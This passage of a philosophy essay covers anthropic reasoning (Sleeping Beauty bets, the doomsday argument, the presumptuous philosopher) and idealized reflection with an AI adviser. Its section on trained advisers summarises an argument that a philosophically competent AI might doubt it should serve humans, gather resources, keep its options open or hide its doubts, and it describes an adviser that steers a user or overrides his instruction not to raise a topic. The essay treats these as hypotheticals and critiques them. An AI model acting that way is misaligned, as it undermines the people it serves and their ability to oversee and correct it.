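The Sunday bet looks fair because the coin is fair. At each waking, she values the second bet at 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10 = 0, since she expects to win it twice if the coin lands tails. Christopher Hitchcock had already found a similar trap for causal halfers. Briggs then showed that nobody can build such a trap for causal thirders or evidential halfers if they bet the same way at every waking, their betting is not evidence about the coin, and the bets have no side effects.

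Briggs reached the same pairings without betting, by asking which belief is most accurate. Suppose Beauty gives heads a probability of *c*, and her inaccuracy is the square of the difference between *c* and the truth, which is 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If we add up her inaccuracy over all her wakings, the expected total is 1/2 × (1 − *c*)² + 1/2 × 2*c*², which is lowest when *c* is 1/3. The 2 in the second term is there because she wakes twice if the coin lands tails. If we instead average her inaccuracy within each experiment, that 2 disappears and the result is lowest when *c* is 1/2. Briggs argues that causal decision theorists should care about the total and evidential decision theorists about the average.

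### How safe are the safe pairings?

Evidential halfers are less secure than causal thirders. Briggs discusses a variant by the philosopher Michael Titelbaum in which a friend rolls a die and leaves a coloured paper by Beauty's bed. If the roll is odd, the paper is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday. If it is even, the colours are reversed. If she wakes and sees red, she can rule out heads with an even roll, because she would then have woken only once and seen blue. Three equally likely combinations of coin and roll remain, and only one includes heads, so even a halfer now gives heads 1/3. She would give the same answer if she saw blue. It seems absurd for the paper to change her answer when its colour tells her nothing about the coin. Briggs counts this against the halfer's rule, and to some extent against evidential decision theory.

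It can also cost her money. Suppose she sees red and thinks she would do the same on seeing blue. She gives tails 2/3 and expects to buy two tickets if the coin landed tails, so she will pay up to 80 cents, like the evidential thirder. In *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, Conitzer (2015) constructs a variant of the problem in which evidential decision theorists accept bets that guarantee a loss, whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument requires that a choice can be evidence about choices made with different but symmetrical information.

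Causal thirders have critics too. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) starts from a more complicated game by Shaw. Shaw argues that thirders choose wrongly in this game and halfers choose rightly, whichever decision theory they follow. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines rules on which Beauty assigns probabilities to her future actions as well as to her present situation.

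These disputes give a principal a reason to work out the best policy directly. Beauty can write down what happens on heads and on tails, and check on Sunday whether a proposed price makes money, without needing a theory that gives the right price in every possible game.

### The presumptuous philosopher

The self-indication assumption has more extreme consequences when the numbers are larger than Sleeping Beauty's two wakings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom showed this with a thought experiment in which physicists have narrowed their search for a final theory to two candidates, which the evidence supports equally. The universe contains a trillion trillion observers on the first theory and a trillion trillion trillion on the second. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. He argues that the second theory has a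 trillion times as many observers, so by the self-indication assumption it is a trillion times as likely to be true.

Suppose the physicists run their experiment, which gives the right answer 999,999 times in a million, and the result favours the smaller universe. The philosopher's odds in favour of the larger universe fall from a trillion to one to about a million to one. Most people find it ridiculous to remain so confident. Under the self-sampling assumption, the two theories start at even odds, and the result makes the odds about a million to one in favour of the smaller universe.

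*The unpresumptuous philosopher* replies that the alternatives to thirding also lead to extreme confidence. Suppose that Beauty wakes once on heads and a million times on tails. If she is a thirder, she is almost certain of tails when she wakes, and returns to one half if she learns that this is the first waking. If she is a halfer of Lewis's kind, she starts at one half, but learning that this is the first waking makes her confident of heads at a million to one, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. A halfer who ignores information about the day avoids both results until she sees something like the coloured paper. If she flipped her own coin fifty times at each waking, so that hardly any two wakings looked alike, she too would become almost certain of tails.

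In *SIA > SSA, part 4*, Carlsmith (2021) defends the presumptuous philosopher. He grants that it is strange to favour a theory just because it implies that more people are in our situation. But he thinks the self-sampling assumption has worse problems, and that we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion.

Armstrong thinks the philosopher's bets depend on what he cares about. Suppose the larger universe has a trillion times as many philosophers like him, all making the same bet. If he cares about the total benefit to everyone, he can reasonably bet on the larger universe at a trillion to one, because a trillion times as many people win if he is right. If he cares only about himself, he should bet at even odds. The self-indication assumption also gives even odds if each universe contains exactly one such philosopher, because he is a trillion times as likely to exist in the larger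 universe but a trillionth as likely to be the one philosopher among its observers.

Both assumptions fail if the universe contains infinitely many observers. The self-indication assumption also fails if the expected number of observers is infinite, even if the actual number is finite. Armstrong's method can still work in an infinite universe if there is a limit to how much is at stake, or if people have only finitely many options.

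### The doomsday argument

The self-sampling assumption has a disturbing consequence of its own. About 60 billion humans have been born so far. Suppose the total number who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. After studying wars, asteroids, diseases and other dangers, you give the smaller total a 5% chance.

The doomsday argument, which goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, tells you to take your own position into account. If you reason as if someone had picked you at random from all humans who will ever live, you have a 1 in 200 billion chance of being roughly where you are if the total is small, and a 1 in 200 trillion chance if it is large. Your early position is therefore 1,000 times as likely on the smaller total:

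(0.05 × 1,000) ÷ (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95) ≈ 0.98

The chance that humanity ends comparatively soon rises from 5% to 98%. At today's birth rate, the remaining 140 billion births would take roughly a thousand years.

The self-indication assumption cancels this shift exactly. If the total is large, there are 1,000 times as many people you might have been, so the assumption multiplies the odds of the larger total by 1,000. Your early position then divides those odds by 1,000, which returns you to the original 5%.

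Armstrong again looks at choices. Suppose an event with a 50% chance of happening would ensure humanity's survival, so that 200 trillion people ever live instead of 200 billion. Someone who wants to raise the average welfare of all humans who ever live can have a ticket that pays $1 if humanity survives or one that pays $1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. A dollar raises the average 1,000 times as much if only 200 billion people ever live, and only the coin ticket can pay out in that case. This person should therefore value the coin ticket about 500 times as highly as the other. They still think survival is just as likely as anyone else does, even though they seem to be betting on extinction.

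### What a principal would do differently

Suppose Leila directs an AI system that manages $100 billion for the benefit of humanity. She is considering a fund for people born after the first 200 billion humans. She estimates that, if those people ever exist, each dollar would do ten times as much good for them as for people alive now. She is also considering a project that will work only if the larger of the two universes is real. She could pay for the physicists' experiment before starting it.

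| Leila's decision | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the distant people exist | about 2% | 95% |
| Value of a dollar in the fund, compared with a dollar spent now | 0.19 | 9.5 |
| Odds of the larger universe | 1 to 1 | 1 trillion to 1 |
| The experiment | pay for it before starting the project | skip it |

Under self-sampling, she would spend the money on people alive now. She might also want to spend more on preventing extinction, since the danger looks so much greater. But the doomsday argument lowers the probability of every future in which prevention succeeds and the population becomes vast, so her efforts also look less likely to work.

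Under self-indication, she would set up the fund and start the project at once. She would also have reason to think that the universe contains a huge number of beings who reason like her. If she then follows evidential decision theory and multiplies the stakes of her choices by the number of these beings, she may be counting them twice, as Beauty did.

If Leila thinks neither assumption is objectively correct, she can ask what she wants to achieve. Suppose she wants to add up the good done to everyone who ever lives. By Armstrong's method, she should then use the ordinary 95% for the distant people, and the fund is worth having. If she rejects it because of a clever argument that they have only a 2% chance, she acts against her own values, and people may lose a great deal. Her 95% could also be wrong because she misjudged the risk of war or disease, which is an ordinary question of fact that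 no choice about anthropics can settle.

### Is it really a matter of choice?

One objection is that the price Beauty should pay for a bet isn't the same thing as her belief about the coin. *Bayesian Beauty* notes the common view that halfers shouldn't bet at the odds that match their beliefs in this problem, which makes it harder to say that beliefs are just betting odds. Beauty might also have no money and still wonder how the coin landed. Armstrong could reply that "how confident should I be?" is ambiguous here, because she could aim to be right in most experiments or at most wakings. But Beauty may feel that she is asking something else, and his only answer would be that we didn't evolve to handle questions about copies and amnesia.

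A related objection is that we shouldn't adjust our beliefs about the world to suit our theory of choice. Briggs admits to mixing practical reasons with reasons for belief, but replies that philosophers have always done this, since the standard arguments for obeying the rules of probability already appeal to avoiding losses. Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) rejects this and defends combining evidential decision theory with the self-indication assumption, the pairing that leads to paying 80 cents. He thinks each has independent support, and calls it "bizarrely ad hoc" to decide how likely something is by first deciding how much correlations between choices matter.

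To explain why losing money isn't a sign of error, DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Brian Hedden, who compares a person at different times to a group of different people. A group can predictably do badly even if none of its members is irrational, and Hedden sees no reason to judge Beauty's Monday and Tuesday selves differently from the members of a group. When Beauty wakes, she cares about the decision in front of her and no longer has the point of view she had on Sunday. A speaker at the University of Oxford's *DPhil Seminar* (2023) also described a variant in which both decision theories lead Beauty into a guaranteed loss, and argued that it is rational for her to accept the loss.

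This defence is strongest for the people created by the machine, who never had a Sunday on which to plan. It is of little help to someone who makes plans in advance. DiGiovanni accepts that it can make sense to commit oneself beforehand, and on Sunday Beauty would want to forbid her later selves from paying 75 cents. Leila is in the same situation when she writes instructions for her AI system. In the discussion below DiGiovanni's post, Wei Dai argued that if people would generally want to commit themselves in this way, most minds may eventually stop changing their beliefs in response to their own position. He finds it strange that a correct way of reasoning should be one that almost nobody uses, though he didn't claim to know what follows. Another commenter compared the pairing to a recipe for purple paint, where you can add the red first or second but don't get purple if you do both.

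Another objection is that many of these problems don't leave us a choice of answer. *Anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* argues that if we know which person we are, we should treat our existence like any other evidence, and that this agrees with the self-indication assumption. The doomsday argument is one such case. There will be exactly one 60-billionth human whether the total is 200 billion or 200 trillion, so that person's existence favours neither, and the chance of the smaller total stays at 5%. In *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, Burock (2025) argues more broadly that the same reasoning applies to anything selected from a group by an uncertain process, and that treating observers as special hides assumptions and bypasses established methods of probability.

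Defenders of the doomsday argument will object that this leaves out how surprisingly early we are. That objection assumes we should reason as if someone had picked us at random from all humans, and since nobody did, they need to justify the assumption. If they can't, Leila should keep her 95% whether she adds or averages, and her values affect only how much a distant person's gain is worth to her. Beauty can't give the same answer, because if the coin lands tails, two wakings fit everything she knows, and she has to decide how much each counts.

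## Reflecting with an AI adviser: mistakes in the method of correction

Beauty can catch her mistake by checking her prices on Sunday, and the gin drinker can catch his by smelling the bottle before he drinks. Someone who wanted to catch every such mistake at once might use idealization, which means valuing whatever they would value if they knew all the facts and had thought everything through. They could still make a mistake in choosing how to think everything through, because there are many ways to do it and some are bad.

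### A house by a lake

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last essay in his series on anti-realism, Lukas Gloor describes his favourite place for this kind of thinking. Suppose Martin has made a fortune and wants to do good with it, but isn't sure what that involves. He moves into a comfortable house by a lake. The outside world is paused, so he can think for as long as he likes. A superintelligent AI adviser that knows many schools of philosophy answers his questions and tries not to push him towards any values.

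The adviser can also run simulations in which Martin talks to historical figures, or lives for a while as someone born poor or of another sex. He can find out what a younger copy of himself would believe after reading the same philosophers in a different order. His copies can write reports for him, and he can let one make the final decision if he trusts it more than himself. When he has finished, he gives the adviser an exact statement of his values.

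Gloor calls the house and everything in it a reflection environment, and what Martin does there a reflection strategy. Together they make up a reflection procedure. Nobody can carry out this procedure today, but people can try to predict what they would conclude if they did. Gloor thinks trying is worth the time if a clearer idea of their values is worth more than the good they could do in the meantime.

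Martin's strategy can range from open-minded, where he learns as much as he can before he favours any view, to conservative, where he guards some opinions, which Gloor calls convictions, against change. For example, if Martin is convinced that preventing suffering matters most, he might use the house only to find out which creatures suffer. A completely conservative person has no use for the house, and a completely open-minded one never leaves it, because he would have to stop looking for reasons to change his values before he could report them. Gloor thinks both extremes are unwise for almost everyone, but that no point between them is best for everyone.

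Someone might object that this is too kind to conservatives, because if Martin could be wrong, he should keep an open mind for as long as possible. Gloor replies that even an open-minded person has to rely on opinions they already have to set up the procedure. If Martin can trust himself to do that, it isn't obvious why he can't trust himself on some moral questions too. He has also had much more practice with ordinary moral questions than with designing experiments on copies of himself.

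Whichever strategy he prefers, Martin has to make decisions like these:

- Company: if he lives alone for years, loneliness may affect what he concludes. If he invites his sister, he may adopt her values because he is fond of her.
- Changes to himself: the adviser could improve his reasoning or let him feel new emotions. He has to decide whether he would trust the person he became.
- Competition: outside, people argue partly to look clever or loyal. Without rivals, Martin might think more carefully, but he might also adopt extreme values that he could never live by.
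- Urgency: nobody in the house is poor or ill, and there are no factory farms to close. Many people build their lives around a problem because they feel desperate about it. In the house, choosing values may feel more like writing a novel he has always meant to write.

A conservative Martin must also decide which opinions to guard, and an open-minded one must decide when he has learned enough.

The order in which Martin hears arguments can also affect which view he settles on. Gloor mentions a model in which people become more attached to a view whenever they settle on it. Suppose Martin has no preference between helping people and helping animals. One argument adds three points to the case for people, another adds three points to the case for animals, and settling on a view adds one more point to it. If he hears the argument about people first, he settles on people, which then has 4 points,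 and the second argument brings animals up to only 3. If he hears the arguments in the opposite order, he settles on animals and stays there. He hears the same two arguments in both cases, and neither contains an error.

### How the reflection can go wrong

Gloor also lists several pitfalls that Martin could avoid in theory but might not in practice. He could have a breakdown in so strange a house, or get so tired of his endless options that he picks some values just to be done with it. The people in his simulations, including his copies, may refuse to cooperate. Outsiders could simulate his stay to influence what he concludes.

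He could also become addicted. Suppose he asks for an experiment to learn how much pleasure makes up for how much pain, and part of it is a pleasure simulation. He could forget the purpose of the experiment and stay in the simulation for centuries.

If he asks the adviser for arguments that convince a lot of people, some may persuade him unfairly, by exploiting a quirk of the human mind. Gloor imagines a story like Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* that converts most of its readers, and a sweet so delicious that people would give up all their other values to eat more of it. To the person eating it, this might feel like discovering a moral truth about sweets.

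The adviser could pressure Martin without anyone intending it. It has to decide what to mention first and how to word it, and it can't do philosophy without some view of how to do it. If it mistakenly thinks it knows his values better than he does, it may steer him towards the values it thinks he has.

The addicted Martin has made a mistake by his own standard, because he came to find out how to do good and has stopped trying. It is harder to say what is wrong with the Martin who now lives for sweets, because he remembers his old values and thinks he held them out of ignorance. Martin can protect himself from this only before he tastes anything, for example by writing down which kinds of change he would refuse to accept. He could also send several copies of himself through the arguments in different orders. If only the copies who ate the sweet end up valuing it, he knows the sweet changed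 their minds, but he still has to decide whether they learned something or lost their judgment.

### Why should an improved self count for more?

If value depends on Martin's own attitudes, it isn't clear why the attitudes he would have after his stay should matter more than those he has now. David Enoch raised this objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005), and Sobel replied to it in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009).

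Enoch compares idealization to repairing a watch. It makes sense to change the battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no point in repairing it, since any reading would be right. A realist can see Martin's stay in the house as a repair that helps him detect what is valuable. A subjectivist thinks Martin's attitudes make things valuable for him, and so seems to have no reason to improve them.

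Subjectivists could say that improved attitudes give more believable results. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but thinks a theory also needs a reason to idealize besides getting the answers we want. Subjectivists could add that people often try to imagine their options more fully before deciding what is good for them. Enoch replies that people do this because they assume, perhaps falsely, that there is an independent truth to find. He concludes that subjectivists have a natural reason to rely on actual desires, which give hopeless results, and no good reason to rely on idealized ones. He exempts philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value, but as Sobel points out, they include many prominent defenders of idealization.

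Sobel's own reply starts with an example about ice cream. To find out which flavour you like best, a careful tester would have you taste each one when you are equally hungry, and would vary the order in case you can still taste your toothpaste when you try the first. These precautions only ensure that you know what each flavour is like. The tester can take them without knowing your favourite in advance or believing that you ought to have a particular one.

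Sobel thinks idealization works the same way. A woman may want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. In a sense, she wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't the marriage she would get. A desire that would survive an accurate understanding of its object is more truly a desire for that object, and this gives subjectivists a reason of their own to prefer it. Sobel also doubts that subjectivists chose idealization to get the answers they wanted, because it is very hard to know what a fully informed person would want, and anyone seeking particular answers would have picked an easier test.

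Enoch was not convinced and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's reply does seem to justify some idealization, because the subjectivist can explain what is wrong with the woman's desire without assuming that marriage has any objective value. But it supports only giving Martin an accurate impression of each option, and much more than that goes on in the house. Even an accurate impression may be impossible. Sobel had argued in earlier work that nobody could compare all their possible first kisses, because after a few they would no longer know what it was like to be kissed for the first time. An accurate impression also gives no protection against the sweet, since anyone who has eaten it knows what it tastes like. And it may not help Martin choose between two options he already understands well.

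### A self with a brain the size of a galaxy

Carlsmith used to regard idealization as his best guess about the nature of value. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he explains why he now thinks it can't provide one authoritative standard, even for a single person.

Carlsmith asks what someone with full information would be like. They would need a memory and concepts far beyond any human's, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world filled with light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. The machines compute something humans have no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and admits it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake.

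Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that created galaxy Joe. But he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has noticed something precious or has become an alien whose tastes no longer have anything to do with Carlsmith's.

If a robot had the goal "maximize paperclips" written in one part of its program, engineers could make it more intelligent and check that the goal stayed the same. People have no separate part that stores their goals. Their beliefs, feelings and habits are mixed together, and idealization is meant to turn this mixture into definite values. On this theory, a person's values are whatever idealization produces, so nobody can require it to leave those values unchanged.

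The same problem arises with less exotic influences. Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no false statements or bad logic, turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. She now thinks it would brainwash her, but if she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes. A test that distrusts any influence that would have worked whatever its content would catch an orator who can convince people of anything. It would also cast doubt on many people's love of their home town, since they would have loved a different one if they had grown up there. And it would miss the novel, which works because of what it says.

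### Three ways to choose a procedure

Carlsmith considers three ways to tell a good procedure from brainwashing, and finds problems with all of them.

Martin might look for a procedure that is best for anyone, whatever they prefer. Full information is the obvious candidate, because it would correct mistakes like Alfred's about his robot puppy and leave Martin with nothing more to learn about the world. But some people care little about the truth and would choose a comforting illusion, and it isn't clear why their values should depend on what they would want without the illusion. A person would also have to change enormously to know everything. Someone deciding whether to have a sick dog put down wouldn't consult a galaxy-sized mind that had started out as the dog, and Carlsmith asks why people should be different. Most importantly, if the facts Martin already has don't settle how he should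 weigh people against animals, having all the facts may not settle it either.

He could add a method for resolving such conflicts. The best known is reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their principles and their judgments about particular cases until they fit together. But this name covers many methods. Kauppinen and Hirvelä's *Reflective Equilibrium* (2022) gives a scheme that generates 256 of them. They differ, for instance, in whether an individual or a group reflects, whether theories about other subjects count, and whether they exclude judgments that are in fact unreliable or only those that seem so to the person.

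In the paper's example, Oona wants to know what makes the distribution of wealth just. She believes that hard work deserves a reward and that the state shouldn't interfere with people's economic choices unless they harm others. She also believes that nobody is morally responsible for anything, because earlier events determine everything people do. She could drop her first two beliefs and adopt a principle of maximizing total well-being, which would fit the rest. Instead, she keeps versions of them and adopts a principle closer to Rawls's, because she trusts her ethical beliefs more than her views on free will. Someone who trusted metaphysics more could start with the same beliefs and end up with the well-being principle.

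A subjectivist can't choose the version of the method that best finds the truth, because there is no correct answer until the method has produced one. Carlsmith considers borrowing standards that work in science, such as simplicity, but this faces Zhao's objection that tidy theories may deserve no preference where there are no facts to find.

Martin could instead use whichever procedure he prefers. This fits the spirit of subjectivism, but he may be as undecided about procedures as about everything else. Telling him to use his favourite is like telling a group that disagrees about how to vote to hold a vote on it. The rule also gives his opinions about procedures an authority that his other opinions lack. Harriet, one of Carlsmith's characters, feels a sadistic wish for a colleague to fail, and wishes she didn't feel it. Most of us side with her second wish, but it isn't clear why a wish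 should take priority just because it is about another wish. Finally, if Martin's preferred procedure is correct by definition, he can't be wrong to prefer it. Yet some people would choose a procedure that fixed their present beliefs for ever, or would happily look at a pattern of pixels that rewrote their values, and these people seem mistaken.

The third option, using the procedure Martin would prefer if he were idealized, is circular. Its appeal is that these people might not choose such procedures if they had thought about it more. But we would first have to know which idealization to use, and that is what we were trying to find out. We could look for a procedure that Martin would approve of after going through it, but many would pass that test. For example, if someone brainwashed him into caring only about paperclips, he would be grateful for the brainwashing.

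Martin could try to avoid the circle by having someone check each step. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, and never taking a step that another ten copies wouldn't approve after a thousand years of their own thought. But Carlsmith could have chosen a hundred copies or a billion years, or had someone check the checkers. Wherever someone stops, they may be relying on a mistake that one more check would have caught. A person who just wants useful advice can stop when it's good enough, but this process is meant to define what is valuable for the person using it, so they can't justify an arbitrary stopping point by saying it's close enough to the truth.

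### Advisers without authority

One can hope that nearly all sensible procedures lead to the same place, so that none of this makes much difference. Even if they don't, they may agree on a lot. Carlsmith says it is unlikely that many of his possible idealized selves want to eat as many bricks as they can, so if he devoted his life to eating bricks, he would be making a mistake by the standard of practically all of them. Martin can use this test without knowing which procedure is best. If his copies disagree about animals but all think spending his fortune on gold statues of himself would be pointless, he has good reason not to do it.

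A commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposed that people change in small steps. They could first fix the most obvious problems with their situation, such as constant danger or destructive conflict, and then let the people they had become decide on the next step. Carlsmith thought this reasonable. Small steps avoid the leap to galaxy Joe, because someone Martin would trust approves each change. But many small changes can still add up to one he would have refused at the start. The commenter also expected the easy improvements to run out quickly.

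Carlsmith concludes that at some point people have to choose. Suppose Martin thinks he should do whatever he would do with full information. Then he gets full information and still has to decide what to do. His rule can't help him, because it depends on the choice he is trying to make. He can escape the circle only by choosing without trying to match anything. Carlsmith admits that he can't fully explain how such a choice differs from picking at random, though he points out that people who make one aren't indifferent between their options.

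Carlsmith therefore treats possible selves as advisers, not judges. A friend of his was upset that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend can reject that self. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere and see other people's lives up close, but is no cleverer than he is. He would be inclined to listen if the ghost told him not to do something, but he would trust it less if it built a civilization and became harder and harder to understand.

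Many idealizers don't want to go this far, because it leaves no single fact about what Martin really values. But he can still make mistakes. He can be wrong about what an adviser would say, trust one because he misunderstands how it reached its view, or do something that every adviser he trusts would oppose. If the advisers he trusts disagree and he has no further reason to prefer one of them, it is up to him which one to follow.

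### Unsure or undecided?

Gloor calls someone's values under-defined if we couldn't identify a unique set of values as theirs even if we knew everything about their beliefs and psychology. Martin could discover that his values are under-defined in two ways. He might finish reflecting and find that no answer appeals to him more than the others. Or he might become confident of an answer each time he reflects, but reach different answers depending on small details of how he reflects.

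Gloor compares moral views to mountains in fog. If the fog lifts and everyone sees the same mountain, realism is true. If they see several, it makes no sense to ask which is the right one. Gloor thinks a person can still commit to one idea of doing good, just as someone can train for the body of a marathon runner while knowing that a sprinter means something else by being fit. A critic might call this arbitrary and ask why anyone would devote their life to a view that other thoughtful people are free to reject. Gloor answers that people do, and that this seems strange only to those who still expect morality to work as realists think it does.

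Under-defined values aren't always a problem. Many gaps would never affect what Martin does, and he may be content to leave others open. Gloor thinks they are a problem when a person would have approached their values differently if they had been better informed. Suppose Martin wrongly believes that there is one true morality and that experts will eventually find it, so he trains himself not to form opinions on anything they dispute. If he would have formed opinions on some of those questions had he known that there might be nothing to find, his mistake has left a gap in his values that he didn't choose.

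In an online discussion, Gloor suggested that Wei Dai may be making a similar mistake about philosophy as a whole. He suspects that Dai may be confusing uncertainty about a question that has an answer with indecision between incompatible ways of reasoning, and so overestimating how hard it is to find the right way to do philosophy. The two can feel the same but call for different responses. Gloor thinks philosophers should describe the options clearly, and people then have to pick one. He compares choosing whether to reason in terms of objective right and wrong to choosing which of two games to play.

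Dai thinks it is too early to say this. He accepts that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, and wishes more people would study that possibility. He thinks people should build up generally useful resources, avoid moral catastrophes, and decide how to use the resources after they have solved moral philosophy. This is a good plan if moral philosophy can be solved, but if Gloor is right, people could wait forever to decide.

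Philosophers draw the same distinction about what people ought to do. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, J. Robert G. Williams separates cases where people ought to do something but can't know what it is from cases where it is indeterminate what they ought to do. He treats explaining how people should decide in the second kind of case as a challenge.

Martin can mistake being undecided for being uncertain, or the reverse. Suppose he is choosing between a charity that extends lives and one that relieves pain, and is undecided, as Mary was about loyalty and her rules. If he thinks he is uncertain, he will keep looking for the correct weights while the people he wanted to help suffer. He may also ask the adviser for the weights and mistake the numbers it invents for a discovery.

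Now suppose he can't decide whether to spend money on improving the lives of farmed shrimp. He has never looked into what shrimp can feel, and he would care a great deal if he learned that they suffer. If he thinks he is merely undecided, he may toss a coin when a few hours of reading could have shown him what to do. People who infer from anti-realism that they can't be wrong about their values are especially likely to make this mistake. Gloor lists that inference among the bad reasons for forming convictions early.

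To tell which situation he is in, Martin can ask what would change his mind. If he can name a fact or a kind of argument that would, he is at least partly uncertain. Otherwise, he may be undecided, or he may have overlooked something. In the house, he could run a thousand copies of himself. If nearly all of them choose the same charity, there was something to find out, but if their choices vary with the weather, he was probably undecided. Outside the house, he can reconsider the question in a few months, hear the arguments in a different order, and see whether his answer stays the same. Dai is right that nobody can be sure a question has no answer just because it feels open. But if Martin has done all this and his answers still vary, he has less and less reason to expect that waiting will help.

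Some anti-realists would keep waiting anyway, as a bet. If there is a moral truth after all, or if reflection would lead them all to the same place, they stand to gain by keeping an open mind, and otherwise they think they lose nothing. Gloor agrees when choosing a view now would feel arbitrary to the person. But someone who has already found a cause worth devoting their life to does have something to lose, because the concern for others that would make them care about the moral truth already makes them care about their cause. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that more reflection would show them something better, and a 30% chance that it would talk them out of their cause for reasons they would now reject. If they care equally about both outcomes, they should keep their conviction.

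Dai has also suggested that idealization might be a temporary theory, useful until someone finds out what morality really is. Defining mathematical truth as whatever an ideal version of us would believe might have helped when people understood mathematics less well, though we wouldn't define it that way now. Carlsmith replied that he used to see idealization this way, since careful reflection is the best anyone can do even if realism is true. He has since become less comfortable with staying neutral about realism, because what people believe about the nature of morality affects their moral reasoning at so many points.

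### Advisers that people have trained

Martin's adviser tries to be neutral about these questions. A real AI system acquires its habits of reasoning from training, and its developers want it to serve people. In December 2025, Wei Dai argued that this could distort its philosophy. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has solved metaethics, so a competent thinker should be uncertain about the nature of values.
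2. On several plausible views, it could be wrong for an AI to serve humans. If there is an objective morality, the AI should probably follow it where it conflicts with what people want. If anyone's real values are those they would reach by reflection, the AI's real values may differ from every human's.
3. A philosophically competent AI would therefore doubt whether it should serve humans. It might gather resources and keep its own options open, as Dai thinks a careful person should.
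4. Such doubts make a system less aligned, so developers who train it to be aligned may suppress the reasoning that leads to them.

Dai suggested that the system might then adopt a strong form of anti-realism. He says it might instead say that it is uncertain about metaethics but never apply this uncertainty to its own values, or it might have doubts and hide them.

Dai assumes that a system's philosophical beliefs can affect what it does. One commenter replied that developers could divide the tasks between systems. One system could do philosophical research without thinking of itself as an agent, another could plan on behalf of people or institutions, and a third could just follow instructions. Another commenter expected an aligned AI to acknowledge moral uncertainty, and asked whether alignment pushes a system towards certainty. The question is reasonable, because a nurse can be unsure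 what makes an act right and still look after her patients reliably. Dai's argument is strongest against the goal of an AI that is completely certain it should serve people, and developers may not need that much certainty. Still, Kimi's answers about decision theory changed after training on a simple game, so training for one purpose could plausibly change a model's philosophical views as a side effect.

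If Dai is right, the bias would affect advice on the question Martin finds hardest. An adviser with a strong anti-realist view might treat all his uncertainty as indecision. If he asked whether he had overlooked a reason to care about shrimp, it might tell him that the choice was his and that no answer could be wrong. This would sound respectful and neutral, so he might not notice that it had discouraged him from looking. An adviser with a strong realist view could make the opposite mistake and send him looking for weights that don't exist.

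Gloor is less worried about who shapes a system's philosophy. He thinks almost all the prominent alignment researchers in his community reason as anti-realists. If they labelled the training data and had also solved alignment more broadly, he would expect to be satisfied with the resulting philosophy. Dai thinks that researchers who build on a mistaken theory of values are likely to make the dangers of bad reflection worse. Gloor and Dai disagree about whether such training would pass on clear thinking or a shared mistake. Asking the trained system couldn't settle this, because its answers would probably reflect the researchers' view.

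Martin can protect himself to some extent. He can ask the adviser to describe each position in a way its supporters would accept as their own. He can also ask whether its advice would change if realism were true, and ask a system trained by different people the same question. If the advisers disagree about whether he is uncertain or undecided, he has learned that neither answer is neutral.

Dai sees a similar conflict in corrigibility, which means an AI accepts correction from the people it works for. He thinks people are often wrong about very important matters, so a corrigible AI would often have to accept mistaken corrections. Suppose Martin gets tired of hearing about shrimp and tells his adviser never to mention them again. If it obeys, it can't pressure him on the subject, but he may never hear the argument that would have changed his mind. If it finds ways to bring shrimp up anyway,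 it puts its own judgment of what he ought to consider above his.

He can make this less likely by instructing the adviser before he starts. For example, he could ask it to tell him once, in plain words, about any argument it expects to change his mind, explain why, and then drop the subject if he asks. He could make an exception for arguments that seem to work like the sweet, and have the adviser describe those without making them. The adviser would then need to judge which arguments those are, so he should also ask for a list of everything it has held back.

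## The coherent Caligula: what cannot be shown to be a mistake

The people in the earlier cases who made mistakes could have discovered them, because something they already cared about counted against what they had chosen. The gin drinker wanted gin, Alex wanted to sail, and Martin went to the house by the lake to find out how to do good. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined someone who cares about nothing that counts against his choice. Bex-Priestley quotes Gibbard's description of a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who "aims solely to maximise the suffering of others". This Caligula knows all the facts and has thought his aim through without finding any conflict in it. Philosophers call such people ideally coherent eccentrics.

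### Looking for Caligula's mistake

We can check Caligula for each kind of mistake in turn:

- False belief: Ruth might change her instruction if she learned that salmon suffer. Caligula already knows that his victims suffer, and that is why he tortures them. If he imagined their pain more vividly, he would only become keener.
- Misjudged priorities: he has a single aim, like the organism that valued only its own death, so he has no other value that this one could fail by.
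- Inconsistency: he always prefers the outcome in which others suffer more. Amounts of suffering don't run in a circle, so his preferences don't either.
- Confused concepts: if illusionists are right about consciousness, he may have to say more exactly what he means by suffering. But so would anyone who wants to reduce suffering, and any definition that rescues their aim will rescue his.
- Decision theory and anthropics: he could make the same errors as Ines or Beauty, and they would cost him victims instead of money. But these are errors in pursuing an aim, and avoiding them would only make him more effective.
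- Faulty reflection: we can add that he has heard every argument in many different orders, that nobody manipulated him, and that he approved of each step.

Street tests a person's values only against that person's other values and the facts, so she has to accept that Caligula's values pass. As Guardo describes her view, Caligula has conclusive reasons to torture people for fun.

### The man who ignores Tuesdays

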